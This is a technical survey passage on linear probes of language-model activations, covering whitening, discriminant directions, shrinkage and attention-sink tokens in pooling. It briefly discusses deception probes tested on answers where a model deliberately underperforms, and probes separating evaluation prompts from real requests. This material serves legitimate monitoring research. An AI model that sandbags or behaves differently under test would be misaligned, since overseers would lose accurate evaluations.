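$$w_{\text{raw},j} = \frac{w_{\text{std},j}}{\sigma_j}, \qquad b_{\text{raw}} = b_{\text{std}} - \sum_j \frac{w_{\text{std},j}\,\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

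In the two-feature example with $\tau = 10$, the standardized weights are 0.073 and 0.018. If these were applied directly to raw data, feature 2 would contribute 1.8 to the score and feature 1 only 0.073, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%. The correct raw weights are 0.073 and 0.00018.

The conversion also reduces the compute needed to run the finished probe. Rathmayr and colleagues combine standardization, the projection onto 512 principal directions and logistic regression into one weight vector, so scoring a response takes a single dot product with its averaged activations. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it, keeps two versions of its probe. One produces the scores used for detection, and the other is a raw direction scaled to length one, used to measure how closely activations align with the probe.

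Converting from standardized to raw units requires dividing weights by $\sigma_j$ but multiplying a displacement, such as the difference between two class means, by $\sigma_j$. This is because means that differ by $d_j$ in standardized units differ by $\sigma_j d_j$ in raw units. The distinction matters for steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

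Even a correctly converted direction can be misleading. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Jiang warns that dividing by $\sigma_j$ gives large raw weights to columns that barely vary. If two columns have equal standardized weights and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the second gets a raw weight 100 times larger, so the direction points almost entirely along that column. The scores are still right, but deleting that direction from the activations removes very little.

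Jiang encountered this in a pretrained Mamba model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, which had learned to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The activations varied about as much along the converted probe direction as along a random one. Deleting the probe direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting all the directions from which a linear probe could read the answer removed almost all of it. The small drop was therefore not evidence that the model didn't use the information. Jiang now disregards the result of deleting a single direction unless the activations vary at least three times as much along it as along a random direction.

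## Whitening and the choice among separating directions

Standardization gives every column the same variance but keeps the correlations between columns, which can also cause errors in a probe. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, an unrelated property $s$ of the text is 3 or −3, and the four combinations are equally common. If column 1 contains $y+s$ and column 2 contains $s$, subtracting column 2 from column 1 recovers the label perfectly. Column 1 by itself always has the sign of $s$, whatever the label.

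On the raw data, a probe with squared-error loss and penalty strength $\tau$ produces scores proportional to $(9+\tau)y+\tau s$. Once $\tau$ exceeds 4.5, the score takes the sign of $s$ and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Standardizing changes little beyond the overall scale, because the columns already have similar variances (10 and 9). The scores become proportional to $(1+\tau)y+\tau s$, and the probe fails once $\tau$ exceeds 0.5. In both cases, the threshold is about half the average column variance.

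The data vary 38 times as much along one principal direction, roughly the sum of the two columns, as along the other, roughly their difference. Standardization does not change this ratio.

### The whitening transform

Whitening equalizes the variance along the principal directions. It takes three steps, with an optional fourth:

1. Subtract the mean vector $\mu$ from every activation vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix and decompose it as $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_k$.
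3. Project each vector onto the principal directions and divide each result by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, which gives $z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x-\mu)$.
4. If the result should resemble the original coordinates, rotate it back by multiplying by $U$.

Whitening without the last step is called PCA whitening, and whitening with it is called ZCA whitening. An L2-penalized probe makes the same predictions with either, since rotating the data doesn't change the probe's predictions. In the example, whitening turns the four points into the corners of a square, and the probe's score is proportional to $y$ at every penalty strength.

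Standardization is enough if the excess variance is in single coordinates, as it is with a typical outlier dimension. But rotating a model's residual stream leaves a dominant direction spread over thousands of coordinates, which standardization can't correct. Whitening corrects the excess variance equally well in both cases.

### What the probe minimizes in whitened coordinates

Holstege and colleagues use whitened coordinates to explain which of many separating directions a probe ends up with. If the classes are separable and the L2 penalty is close to zero, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Let $v_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_k^\top w$, where $u_k$ is the $k$-th principal direction, so that $v_k$ is the change in the score when the data move by one standard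 deviation along $u_k$. The max-margin problem is then

$$\min_v \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,v^\top z_i\ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Dividing by $\lambda_k$ makes high-variance directions add less to the quantity the probe minimizes, as it did for single columns. After whitening, the probe minimizes $\sum_k v_k^2$, so these directions lose their advantage. The same holds for a fixed penalty.

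In the original coordinates, the whitened problem minimizes the sum of the training examples' squared scores. Each score must still be at least 1 on the correct side, so the ideal solution gives every example exactly 1 or −1. A probe that classifies birds by photo background can't easily achieve this, because it gives high scores to typical pictures and low or wrong scores to exceptions such as a duck on grass. A feature that fits all the examples can give them scores of equal size, so whitening should favour such a feature if the data contain one.

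### Experiments with misleading features

Holstege and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples. A core feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A misleading feature is five times as large and matches the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The remaining features, up to about twice as many as there are examples, are noise.

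A rough calculation shows why a probe on raw data fails. Getting a score of 1 from the core feature takes a squared weight of 1. Getting it from the misleading feature takes only 0.04, but the probe must then correct the 100 examples where that feature is wrong. With about 2,000 noise features, it can memorize each of these examples by adding about 0.01 to the total squared weight. If one ignores the small overlaps between the examples' noise, the solution with the smallest total squared weight gets 0.51 of the score from the core feature and 0.49 from the misleading one. When the two features disagree in a new example, they nearly cancel out.

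Holstege and colleagues derive exact limits for the whitened probe on large datasets with more noise features than examples. With the same settings, the core feature contributes 0.97 and the misleading one 0.02. In the simulations, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still did much better than raw data when there were more.

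These limits are the weights that an ordinary linear regression on the two features would assign. Whitening therefore removes the advantage that the misleading feature gets from its scale, but the probe can still rely on that feature if it is useful in training. If the noise in both features had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the formula would give contributions of 0.40 and 0.24, and the probe would again depend heavily on the misleading feature.

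The paper also reports results on three standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the misleading attribute is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the misleading attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the label is how two sentences are related and the misleading attribute is the presence of a negation word. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text, then trained logistic regression probes on the last layer. They tuned the penalty separately for raw, standardized and whitened features, so a badly chosen penalty strength is unlikely to explain the differences.

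On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over raw features and by 23.6 over standardized ones, so standardizing did about 10 points worse than leaving the features alone. Whitening also significantly improved results on CelebA but did not significantly change them on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not lie along high-variance directions, in which case removing the preference for those directions would make little difference.

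They also added whitening to three existing methods for making probes robust, and it helped two of them on Waterbirds. Most other differences in worst-group accuracy were not significant, though one method, which removes columns linked to errors, lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. A few average accuracies on CelebA fell by less than a point.

The appendix repeats the main comparison with two newer models, the image transformer DINO ViT-B/16 and the text model DeBERTa-v3. The results were similar, except that standardizing worked about as well as whitening on CelebA. None of these models is a current generative language model, and all the probes use the last layer of a network fine-tuned on the same task. The comparison therefore doesn't cover probes on a middle layer of an unmodified language model.

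### From the mean difference to the discriminant direction

Another simple probe for language models uses the difference between the class means, $\Delta\mu=\mu^+-\mu^-$, and scores a vector by $\Delta\mu^\top x$. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* and use it to separate true from false statements in Llama 2. It needs no optimization, but it ignores how the vectors vary within each class. In the two-column example, the mean difference is $(2, 0)$, so the probe uses only column 1 and is right half the time.

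When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for this with

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the vectors after subtracting each class's own mean. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It amounts to whitening the data with $\Sigma_W$ and then using the mean difference. With a little noise added to both columns so that the inverse exists, the correction turns $(2,0)$ into a direction close to $(1,-1)$, which subtracts $s$ and leaves the label. If the variance within each class is the same in every direction, the correction changes nothing, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

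Whitening normally uses the covariance of all the data, not $\Sigma_W$. Both give the same direction as long as both matrices can be inverted, because they differ only by a term along $\Delta\mu$. Marks and Tegmark also prove that LDA and logistic regression find the same direction given unlimited data, if the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance.

The correction matters a great deal in current language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the family

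$$w_\alpha \propto (\Sigma_W+\alpha I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using truthfulness and sentiment as labels. A large $\alpha$ gives the plain mean difference, and a smaller one corrects more for the covariance. They read the last token of each text at a layer a little under halfway through the network. The best probes had $\alpha$ close to the average variance per dimension and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out data. The plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

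One reason may be that the label often lies along a direction with little variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the LDA direction for sycophancy in a Gemma model held 0.1% of the total variance, while the largest remaining principal direction held 46.6%. For the LDA direction to influence the output of an L2-penalized probe on the raw data as much as that principal direction, the penalty would have to be 466 times as large. The 0.1% figure partly reflects the method, though, since LDA favors directions with little variance within each class.

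The best direction for reading a label is often a poor one for changing the model's behaviour. In the two-column example, changing the label moves only column 1, whereas a step along $(1,-1)$ also changes column 2. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of Llama 2 13B to make it treat false statements as true. On a scale where 1 means the model rated false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, the mean difference from a dataset about cities scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with $\alpha$ equal to the average variance had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

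### When examples are scarce

Whitening depends on small eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate. Suppose every direction truly has a variance of 1. With ten times as many examples as dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance range from about 0.47 to 1.73. With twice as many, they range from about 0.09 to 2.9. When there are about as many examples as dimensions, the smallest eigenvalues approach zero, and dividing by their square roots inflates directions whose variance looks small only by chance. The probe can then use these directions to fit the training labels.

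Holstege and colleagues show this failure in simulations. Whitening with the plain covariance estimate performed poorly when there were about as many noise features as examples, and better when there were more or fewer. When the ratio $\psi$ of noise features to examples is greater than 1, the squared length of the noise weights in their formula is proportional to $\psi/(\psi-1)$, which is 2 for $\psi=2$ but 101 for $\psi=1.01$.

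With more dimensions than examples, the covariance has no inverse, and whitening uses only the directions in which the training data vary. Holstege and colleagues show that if the labels are balanced and the centered training vectors span as many dimensions as possible, the whitened max-margin solution is

$$w=\frac{1}{n-1}\hat\Sigma^{\dagger}X^\top y \;\propto\; \hat\Sigma^{\dagger}\Delta\mu$$

where the rows of $X$ are the centered training vectors, $y$ lists their labels and $\hat\Sigma^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero. The solution has the form of LDA, with the covariance of all the data in place of $\Sigma_W$. It gives every training example a score of exactly 1 or −1, so it must be perpendicular to every difference between two training examples of the same class. Only the part of the mean difference outside those differences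 is left. Sadeghi and Becker's family approaches the same direction as $\alpha$ goes to zero, and their probes did best far from that end.

Using the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_W$ instead can be worse. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) analyses a family of discriminant methods for training sets with the same small number of examples per class. Implementations that drop the directions with no within-class variance discard exactly the subspace that contains the differences between the classes. What remains is partly rounding error, and the accuracy of one method changed by up to 57 percentage points depending on the number of processor threads.

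The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated eigenvalues towards a common value:

$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\hat\Sigma+\gamma\bar\lambda I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives the probe the same direction as adding a constant to every eigenvalue. Sadeghi and Becker's optimum corresponds to a $\gamma$ of around one half, which is heavy shrinkage. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator calculates $\gamma$ from the data. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses it in an LDA probe that distinguishes human text from a language model's. In the simulations of *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025), the advantage of LDA with this estimator over classical LDA grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

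Holstege and colleagues use a later version that adjusts each eigenvalue separately. On their benchmarks it was not significantly better than the plain estimate, perhaps because the number of examples was not close to the number of dimensions.

Tuning the L2 penalty cannot replace shrinkage. With squared-error loss, a penalty on fully whitened data multiplies every weight by the same factor, $1/(1+\tau)$, which changes no prediction. Logistic regression behaves slightly differently, but its penalty also no longer suppresses low-variance directions more than others.

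Sink tokens can make even slight shrinkage too strong by inflating the average eigenvalue. If one vector in a hundred comes from the first token of a text, the massive activations in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B raise the largest eigenvalue to around 87,000 and the average to about 21, while a typical dimension has a variance of roughly 0.1. Shrinkage with $\gamma=0.01$ would then add 0.21 to every eigenvalue, about twice the variance of a typical dimension.

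A floor based on the largest eigenvalue has the same weakness. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds $10^{-4}$ of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue when whitening activations. Here that would be about 8.7, so whitening would divide all the ordinary directions by nearly the same number and hardly whiten them. As with standardization, the researcher has to drop the sink tokens first.

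The most discouraging results for whitening come from work without shrinkage. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) whitened the sentence vectors of eight models in five ways and trained classifiers without hidden layers. Average accuracy fell for all eight models. The table gives percent accuracy before and after whitening on five of the seven datasets.

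| Dataset | Examples | BERT (768 dimensions) | Llama 2 (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 1,513 | 72.7 → 67.5 | 72.3 → 66.8 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 3,777 | 86.2 → 82.2 | 89.2 → 61.3 |
| Question types (TREC) | 5,956 | 86.7 → 83.7 | 89.3 → 61.0 |
| Subjectivity (SUBJ) | 10,002 | 95.2 → 93.3 | 96.2 → 86.3 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 10,664 | 81.0 → 78.8 | 87.1 → 76.0 |

Whitening lowered Llama 2's score by 28 points on the two datasets where the number of examples was closest to the model's 4,096 dimensions, and by 10 or 11 points on those with over 10,000 examples. BERT, which has far fewer dimensions, lost only 2 to 5 points. The paraphrase task fits this pattern less well, but even the raw vectors did little better there than always guessing the more common answer. Much of the loss therefore looks like the estimation problem that shrinkage addresses. The paper's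 recommendation against whitening is sound for plain whitening on small datasets, but it doesn't settle whether to use whitening with shrinkage.

### Does whitening discard useful information?

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection. It studies models, including linear ones, whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. It proves that if such a model is trained by gradient descent, its predictions depend on the inputs only through a matrix $K$ of dot products between examples. Whitening removes information from this matrix. It removes all of it when there are at least as many dimensions as examples, because the examples then all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another.

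Computing the whitening on training and test data together makes every test example perpendicular to every training example. A linear probe that starts from zero is a weighted sum of training examples, so it gives every test example a score of zero. Computing the whitening on the training data alone keeps the dot products between training and test examples informative, and the probe can still interpolate. In their published procedure, Forooghi and colleagues seem to whiten each dataset as a whole, which might have added to the losses on their smaller datasets.

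Wadia and colleagues trained a linear model, similar to a probe, on the 512 outputs of an untrained image network. Its best test accuracy was always lower with whitened data. This is partly because early stopping on raw data leaves out the directions with the least variance, which helps if those directions are mostly noise. Whitening removes this advantage. In small multilayer networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a gap of 20% remained even with about ten times as many examples as input dimensions.

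The objection is weaker for a linear probe than the theorem may suggest. Whitening, like standardization, doesn't change the predictions of a fully trained squared-error probe when there is no penalty and there are more examples than dimensions. The theory also predicts little harm when examples greatly outnumber dimensions, and Wadia and colleagues expect that regularizing the whitening may largely resolve the problem. Shrinkage regularizes the whitening by keeping some of the differences between the eigenvalues.

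Holstege and colleagues accept that whitening removes information but argue that the lost information favours misleading features. Wadia and colleagues tested on data like the training data, where high-variance directions may well be helpful, whereas Holstege and colleagues looked at the groups within the data for which the usual association fails. Neither result shows which directions matter for a new label, so a researcher has to compare raw and whitened probes on held-out data that resemble the intended use.

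### Distance-based methods and linear probes

Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that equal variance in all directions conflicts with clustering. Tight clusters require small distances within each class and large distances between classes. Equal variance requires the points to spread out evenly, which also increases the distances within classes. The argument also applies to a linear classifier, which would collapse each class to a single point if it could move the points freely.

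Mickus and Attieh tested this by training word and sentence vectors directly on four classification tasks. Over 1,000 updates, they tracked how evenly the variance was spread and how well the vectors clustered by label. The two measures were negatively correlated, at −0.808 for film review sentiment, −0.878 for relations between sentences, −0.947 for parts of speech and −0.978 for broad word meanings. These correlations describe vectors changing during training. The experiment used no held-out data, and Mickus and Attieh note that their argument doesn't cover performance on such data.

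A linear probe can't change the frozen activations it is trained on, but it can separate classes that don't form clusters. For example, the activations might have 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions with a variance of 1, where the first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other and the rest are unrelated to the label. The average squared distance between two examples is then 8,190 within a class and 8,194 between classes. The classes hardly form clusters, yet a probe that uses only the first dimension is always right. Like standardization, whitening with an invertible covariance can't change whether the classes are linearly separable.

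Methods that compare distances, such as clustering or nearest-neighbour search, have no weights to compensate for a change of scale, so whitening changes their results directly. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and Llama vectors but worsened them for several models fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors.

The outcome also varied between models in Qu's tests, which used four text datasets and 2 to 10 examples per class. One baseline was the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns an example to the class with the closest mean. With vectors from E5-Mistral, which is built on a generative language model, LDA with shrinkage beat both this rule and a tuned linear probe in all 16 settings, by 7.1 points on average for the rule and 3.1 for the probe. With vectors from BGE-large, a bidirectional model, LDA with shrinkage did worse than the nearest-centroid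 rule every time. Reducing the E5-Mistral vectors to the 1,024 dimensions of BGE-large didn't remove the advantage of whitening, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain the difference between the models.

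## Pooling over tokens when one of them is a sink

A probe that classifies whole texts needs one vector per text, and the most common way to get one is to average the vectors of the tokens. If the average includes a sink token, its massive activations can outweigh everything else in the text. Let $s$ be the sink's vector and $m$ the average of the other tokens in a text of $T$ tokens. The pooled vector is then

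$$\bar x = \frac{s}{T} + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)m$$

Since $s$ is nearly the same for every text, the first term depends almost entirely on $T$. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that the sink's largest entry in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557. After pooling, it adds about 51 to its dimension in a 50-token text and about 13 in a 200-token text, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2, so the pooled dimension encodes text length. The entry varies by only 5.5% from text to text, so one could recover the length of a 50-token text from this dimension to within about three tokens.

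The first period or line break is also a sink in this model and probably has a value of about 802 in the same dimension. It would add another 16 to that dimension's pooled value in a 50-token text, and a 66-token text with a period would have the same pooled value as a 50-token text without one.

These are illustrative calculations from published values, and they apply only to the middle layers, where the massive activations are present.

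### How a probe can score well on length or punctuation

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect deceptive answers on a dataset where the deceptive answers have 40 to 60 tokens and the honest ones have 80 to 120. With the values above, the pooled value in the sink's largest dimension ranges from 43 to 64 for the deceptive answers and from 21 to 32 for the honest ones. A threshold of 37 separates the two classes almost perfectly, although the dimension holds no information about deception. Punctuation can have the same effect if one class consists of full sentences and the other of fragments without periods or line breaks.

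An L2 penalty on raw data makes this worse. The sink's dimension would have a standard deviation of about 14 over these texts. An ordinary dimension with a variance of 0.1 across tokens would have a standard deviation of only about 0.04 after averaging over 50 tokens, if the tokens were independent. For the same influence on the score, the penalty on the sink's dimension would be roughly 100,000 times smaller. Standardizing the pooled vectors removes this advantage, but the dimension still encodes length, which the probe can use.

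Labels often correlate with text length. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that length alone separated harmful from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.80 in a dataset that researchers use to study refusal. For a dataset of test questions and ordinary user requests, the AUROC was 0.60.

Because the probe is linear, its score splits exactly into a part from the sink and a part from everything else:

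$$w^\top\bar x + b = \frac{w^\top s}{T} + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)w^\top m + b$$

A researcher can compute the AUROC of the first part by itself. A high value means the sink alone could account for much of the probe's performance. A value near 0.5 doesn't rule out a length confound, because the other tokens can also carry information about length.

A placebo test checks for both routes. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier finding that Reddit comments by conservatives, but not those by liberals, had become more alike after late 2022. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any month and either group. The placebo data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The same test would work for a probe. If the probe still predicts the original labels after each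 test text is replaced with an unrelated one of equal length, it relies on length.

### Similarity between pooled vectors

The sink also adds the same direction to every pooled vector, which makes unrelated texts look alike. In Llama 2 7B, the sink's vector has a length of about 2,968. Suppose that the rest of each pooled vector has length 10 and is perpendicular both to the sink and to the corresponding part of any unrelated text. The cosine similarity of two unrelated texts of $T$ tokens is then

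$$\cos = \frac{(2968/T)^2}{(2968/T)^2+10^2}$$

This gives 0.97 for two 50-token texts and 0.69 for two 200-token texts. The length of 10 is an assumption, but there is some evidence that ordinary tokens are nearly perpendicular to sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) reports this in an early layer of a speech recognition model built on Llama 3.2 3B. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that the similarity between the sink and other tokens drops sharply just after the sink forms, then tends to rise with depth. Unrelated texts could therefore be even more similar in deeper layers than in this calculation.

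Centering removes the sink's contribution only if all texts have the same length. Subtracting the average pooled vector of the dataset leaves

$$s\left(\frac{1}{T}-\overline{1/T}\right)$$

where $\overline{1/T}$ is the average of $1/T$ over the dataset. If every text has 50 tokens, this is zero apart from the small variation in $s$ itself. If half the texts have 50 tokens and half have 200, the remainder is $0.0075s$ for the short texts and $-0.0075s$ for the long ones, and either has a length of about 22. In the table, the content parts average to zero over the dataset.

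| Two unrelated texts | Cosine similarity, raw | Cosine similarity, centered |
|---|---|---|
| Both 50 tokens | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Both 200 tokens | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| One of each | 0.82 | −0.83 |

Centering has turned a direction that all the texts shared into two opposite clusters, one for each length. The same happens with texts of equal length if only some contain a period that acts as a sink.

Liu and Shu found a similar pattern in real data, although they attribute it to a direction shared by all tokens rather than a sink. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words and averaged the token vectors from DeBERTa-v3. After centering, the average similarity between comments was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. They recommend comparing texts only within groups of similar length, then averaging the results across groups. This would also work for a sink if the groups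 were narrow enough.

Before centering, the similarity in their data rose with length, from 0.904 to 0.968, whereas a single sink should make short texts the most similar. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the rise from a simple model. Each token vector is the sum of a shared mean $\mu$ and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging keeps the mean and shrinks the noise, so the expected similarity of two texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens is about

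$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

With $\rho=10$, this is 0.50 for two 10-token texts and 0.94 for two 150-token texts. Leaving out the sink therefore doesn't make pooled similarity independent of length. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes that length is the main cause of such clustering. In its experiments, joining different sentences into one text brought embeddings closer than repeating the same sentence did, which suggests that variety of meaning within a text matters more than length. That argument doesn't apply to a sink, because its share of the average depends on $T$ regardless of the text's meaning.

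Both mechanisms may affect Mitra and Kumar's own data. They compared programs that solve the same problem in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, using four code models. The ratio of the programs' lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how much closer the other languages were to Python than to one another. But three of the models are versions of CodeLlama, which Meta built on Llama 2, and the researchers averaged over all token positions in the middle layers. With the illustrative values above, two programs with identical content would have a similarity of 1 if both had 100 tokens, but 0.96 if one had 100 and the other 200. A sink could therefore also make similarity depend on the length ratio. Repeating the comparison without the first token would help separate the two explanations.

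### Leaving sink tokens out of the average

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the average but keep it in the model's input. Removing it from the input can change every other vector. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only if the input includes the BOS token. Gemma 3 models have them either way, but the activations are much smaller without BOS. All the Gemma models also predicted text worse without BOS.

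Filtering out the sink by position is more reliable than looking for the BOS token by name. Qwen3 4B has no BOS token, so a filter that looks for one removes nothing, and the first ordinary token stays in the average as a sink. Developers differ on whether to add BOS, perhaps because the choice matters little for performance. Peng and colleagues trained models with and without BOS, and the two versions did about equally well on most benchmarks. The convention can also differ within one family. Noël notes that OLMo 2 32B doesn't add BOS although the smaller OLMo 2 models do, and drops BOS from the average to make the models comparable. However, if the 32B model forms a sink at its first ordinary token, removing only BOS would leave that sink in the average.

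Dropping the first token is also not enough if other tokens act as sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the first period would still add about 16 to a 50-token average, which is 80 times the median magnitude, while texts without a period or line break would get no such addition. The pooled dimension would then depend mainly on punctuation instead of length. Dropping the first token would also miss the sink-like vectors that Yona and colleagues found in long runs of a repeated word. Fine-tuning can create more sinks. In the speech models that Anand and colleagues studied, tokens marking the start and end of the audio or video, and some tokens of the instruction prompt, became sinks only during fine-tuning.

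A threshold on vector length, such as dropping every token whose vector is more than ten times as long as the median token's, can catch sinks at any position. This should work well where ordinary tokens have similar lengths. In the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the first token stood out, and the variation in length at each position levelled off after the first few tokens. Over all prompt tokens in Qwen2.5 7B, they found that the standard deviation of the lengths was 479% of the mean. One sink can produce variation about that large. If 49 tokens have length 1 and the sink has length 100, the standard deviation is 465% of the mean. In Gemma, lengths varied widely in most layers, so a threshold there is more likely to remove ordinary tokens or miss a sink.

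Other rules flag tokens with extreme values in individual dimensions. Anand and colleagues flag a token if any of its values is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. In their models, this picked out exactly the sink tokens in every layer except the first and last. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) applies a threshold to dimensions already known to hold the large values. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model for images and text, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. LLaVA's language model derives from Llama 2 7B, which has large values in the same two dimensions, so a list made for a base model may also work for its fine-tuned versions.

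All these thresholds depend on the layer. Before the massive activations appear and after the model cancels them, there may be no tokens above the cut-off, so the average would cover different tokens at different layers. To compare layers, a researcher should identify the sinks once, at a middle layer, and drop the same tokens at every layer. The number of dropped tokens should also be similar in both classes. If one class has more punctuation, more of its tokens will be dropped, and its averages will cover a smaller share of each text.

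Few studies directly compare probes with and without the first token. One of the clearest before-and-after comparisons uses protein models and doesn't involve a probe. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that had included the BOS token of one model family and the end-of-sequence token of another. Removing these tokens increased the effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the data spread over, but it still rose and fell across layers in the same way. The results of a separate analysis of how much context affects each vector hardly changed.

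For language models, Noël provides indirect evidence. The study measured how well a direction in the averaged activations separated prompts that test a model from ordinary requests. It compared 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with published descriptions, that differed in which layers they used, whether they dropped BOS and whitespace tokens, whether they truncated long prompts and how they encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor, but Noël gives no separate figure for BOS. During the project, changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of one of the main results.

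*Look Both Ways and No Sink* (2025) reports better text embeddings from language models after suppressing attention sinks, without further training. The method also lets each token attend to later ones, and it changes the model's computation instead of the pooling. We therefore can't infer from the improvement how much a probe would gain from leaving the sink out of the average.

### Max pooling and the last token

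Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension over all tokens. In the dimension where the sink has 2,557, the sink supplies the maximum for every text. The result doesn't depend on length, but it hides the other tokens' values there, and its standard deviation of 141 gives an L2-penalized probe a high-variance column of noise. In the dimension where the sink has −1,507, it never supplies the maximum. Wherever the sink doesn't supply the maximum, the result tends to increase with length, because a longer text has more chances to produce a large value. The largest of 50 normally distributed values averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 200 averages about 2.75.

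Some detectors instead compute a score for each token and take the highest. If the probe gives the sink a high score, that score becomes the result for every text. Sadeghi and Becker tried this scoring with directions estimated at the last token, and it did worse than reading the last token alone for every model and both labels. They attribute the drop to the directions not transferring from the last token to the others. A sink could also hurt performance, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

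Reading only the last token avoids pooling, but the last token can be a sink. Llama 2 7B produces massive activations at the first period in a text, which is the last token of a one-sentence text but comes earlier in a two-sentence text, where the last token is ordinary. If a dataset mixes the two, a probe could use this difference to detect the number of sentences. Chat prompts often end with template tokens, which can also be sinks, so researchers should check the norm of the vector at the chosen position.

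Whether averaging works better than reading the last token depends on the task. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, averaging raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found that the best method depended on the behaviour and the data. For their probe of high-stakes situations, they excluded chat-template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes. Including them would have diluted the difference between the classes.

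The choice of tokens to average can change a probe's result even if the average excludes the prompt's sinks. The forum post *A deception probe result changed* trained deception probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on answers in which a model deliberately underperforms, leaving all prompt tokens out of the averages. Replacing the original answers with a fixed one-sentence template raised the AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 for a probe on the average of the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 for a probe on the last four tokens. A difference between pooling methods is therefore not by itself evidence of a sink.

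### Averaging scores and attention probes

Another option is to score every token and average the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio do. For a linear probe, this changes nothing:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^\top h_t+b\right) = w^\top\bar x+b$$

The sink has exactly the same influence as before. If $w$ has a weight of 0.01 in the sink's largest dimension, that dimension adds about 26 to the sink token's score. This raises the average by 0.51 over 50 tokens and by 0.13 over 200. If each score is converted to a probability before averaging, the sink can add at most $1/T$ to the average, or 0.02 for a 50-token text.

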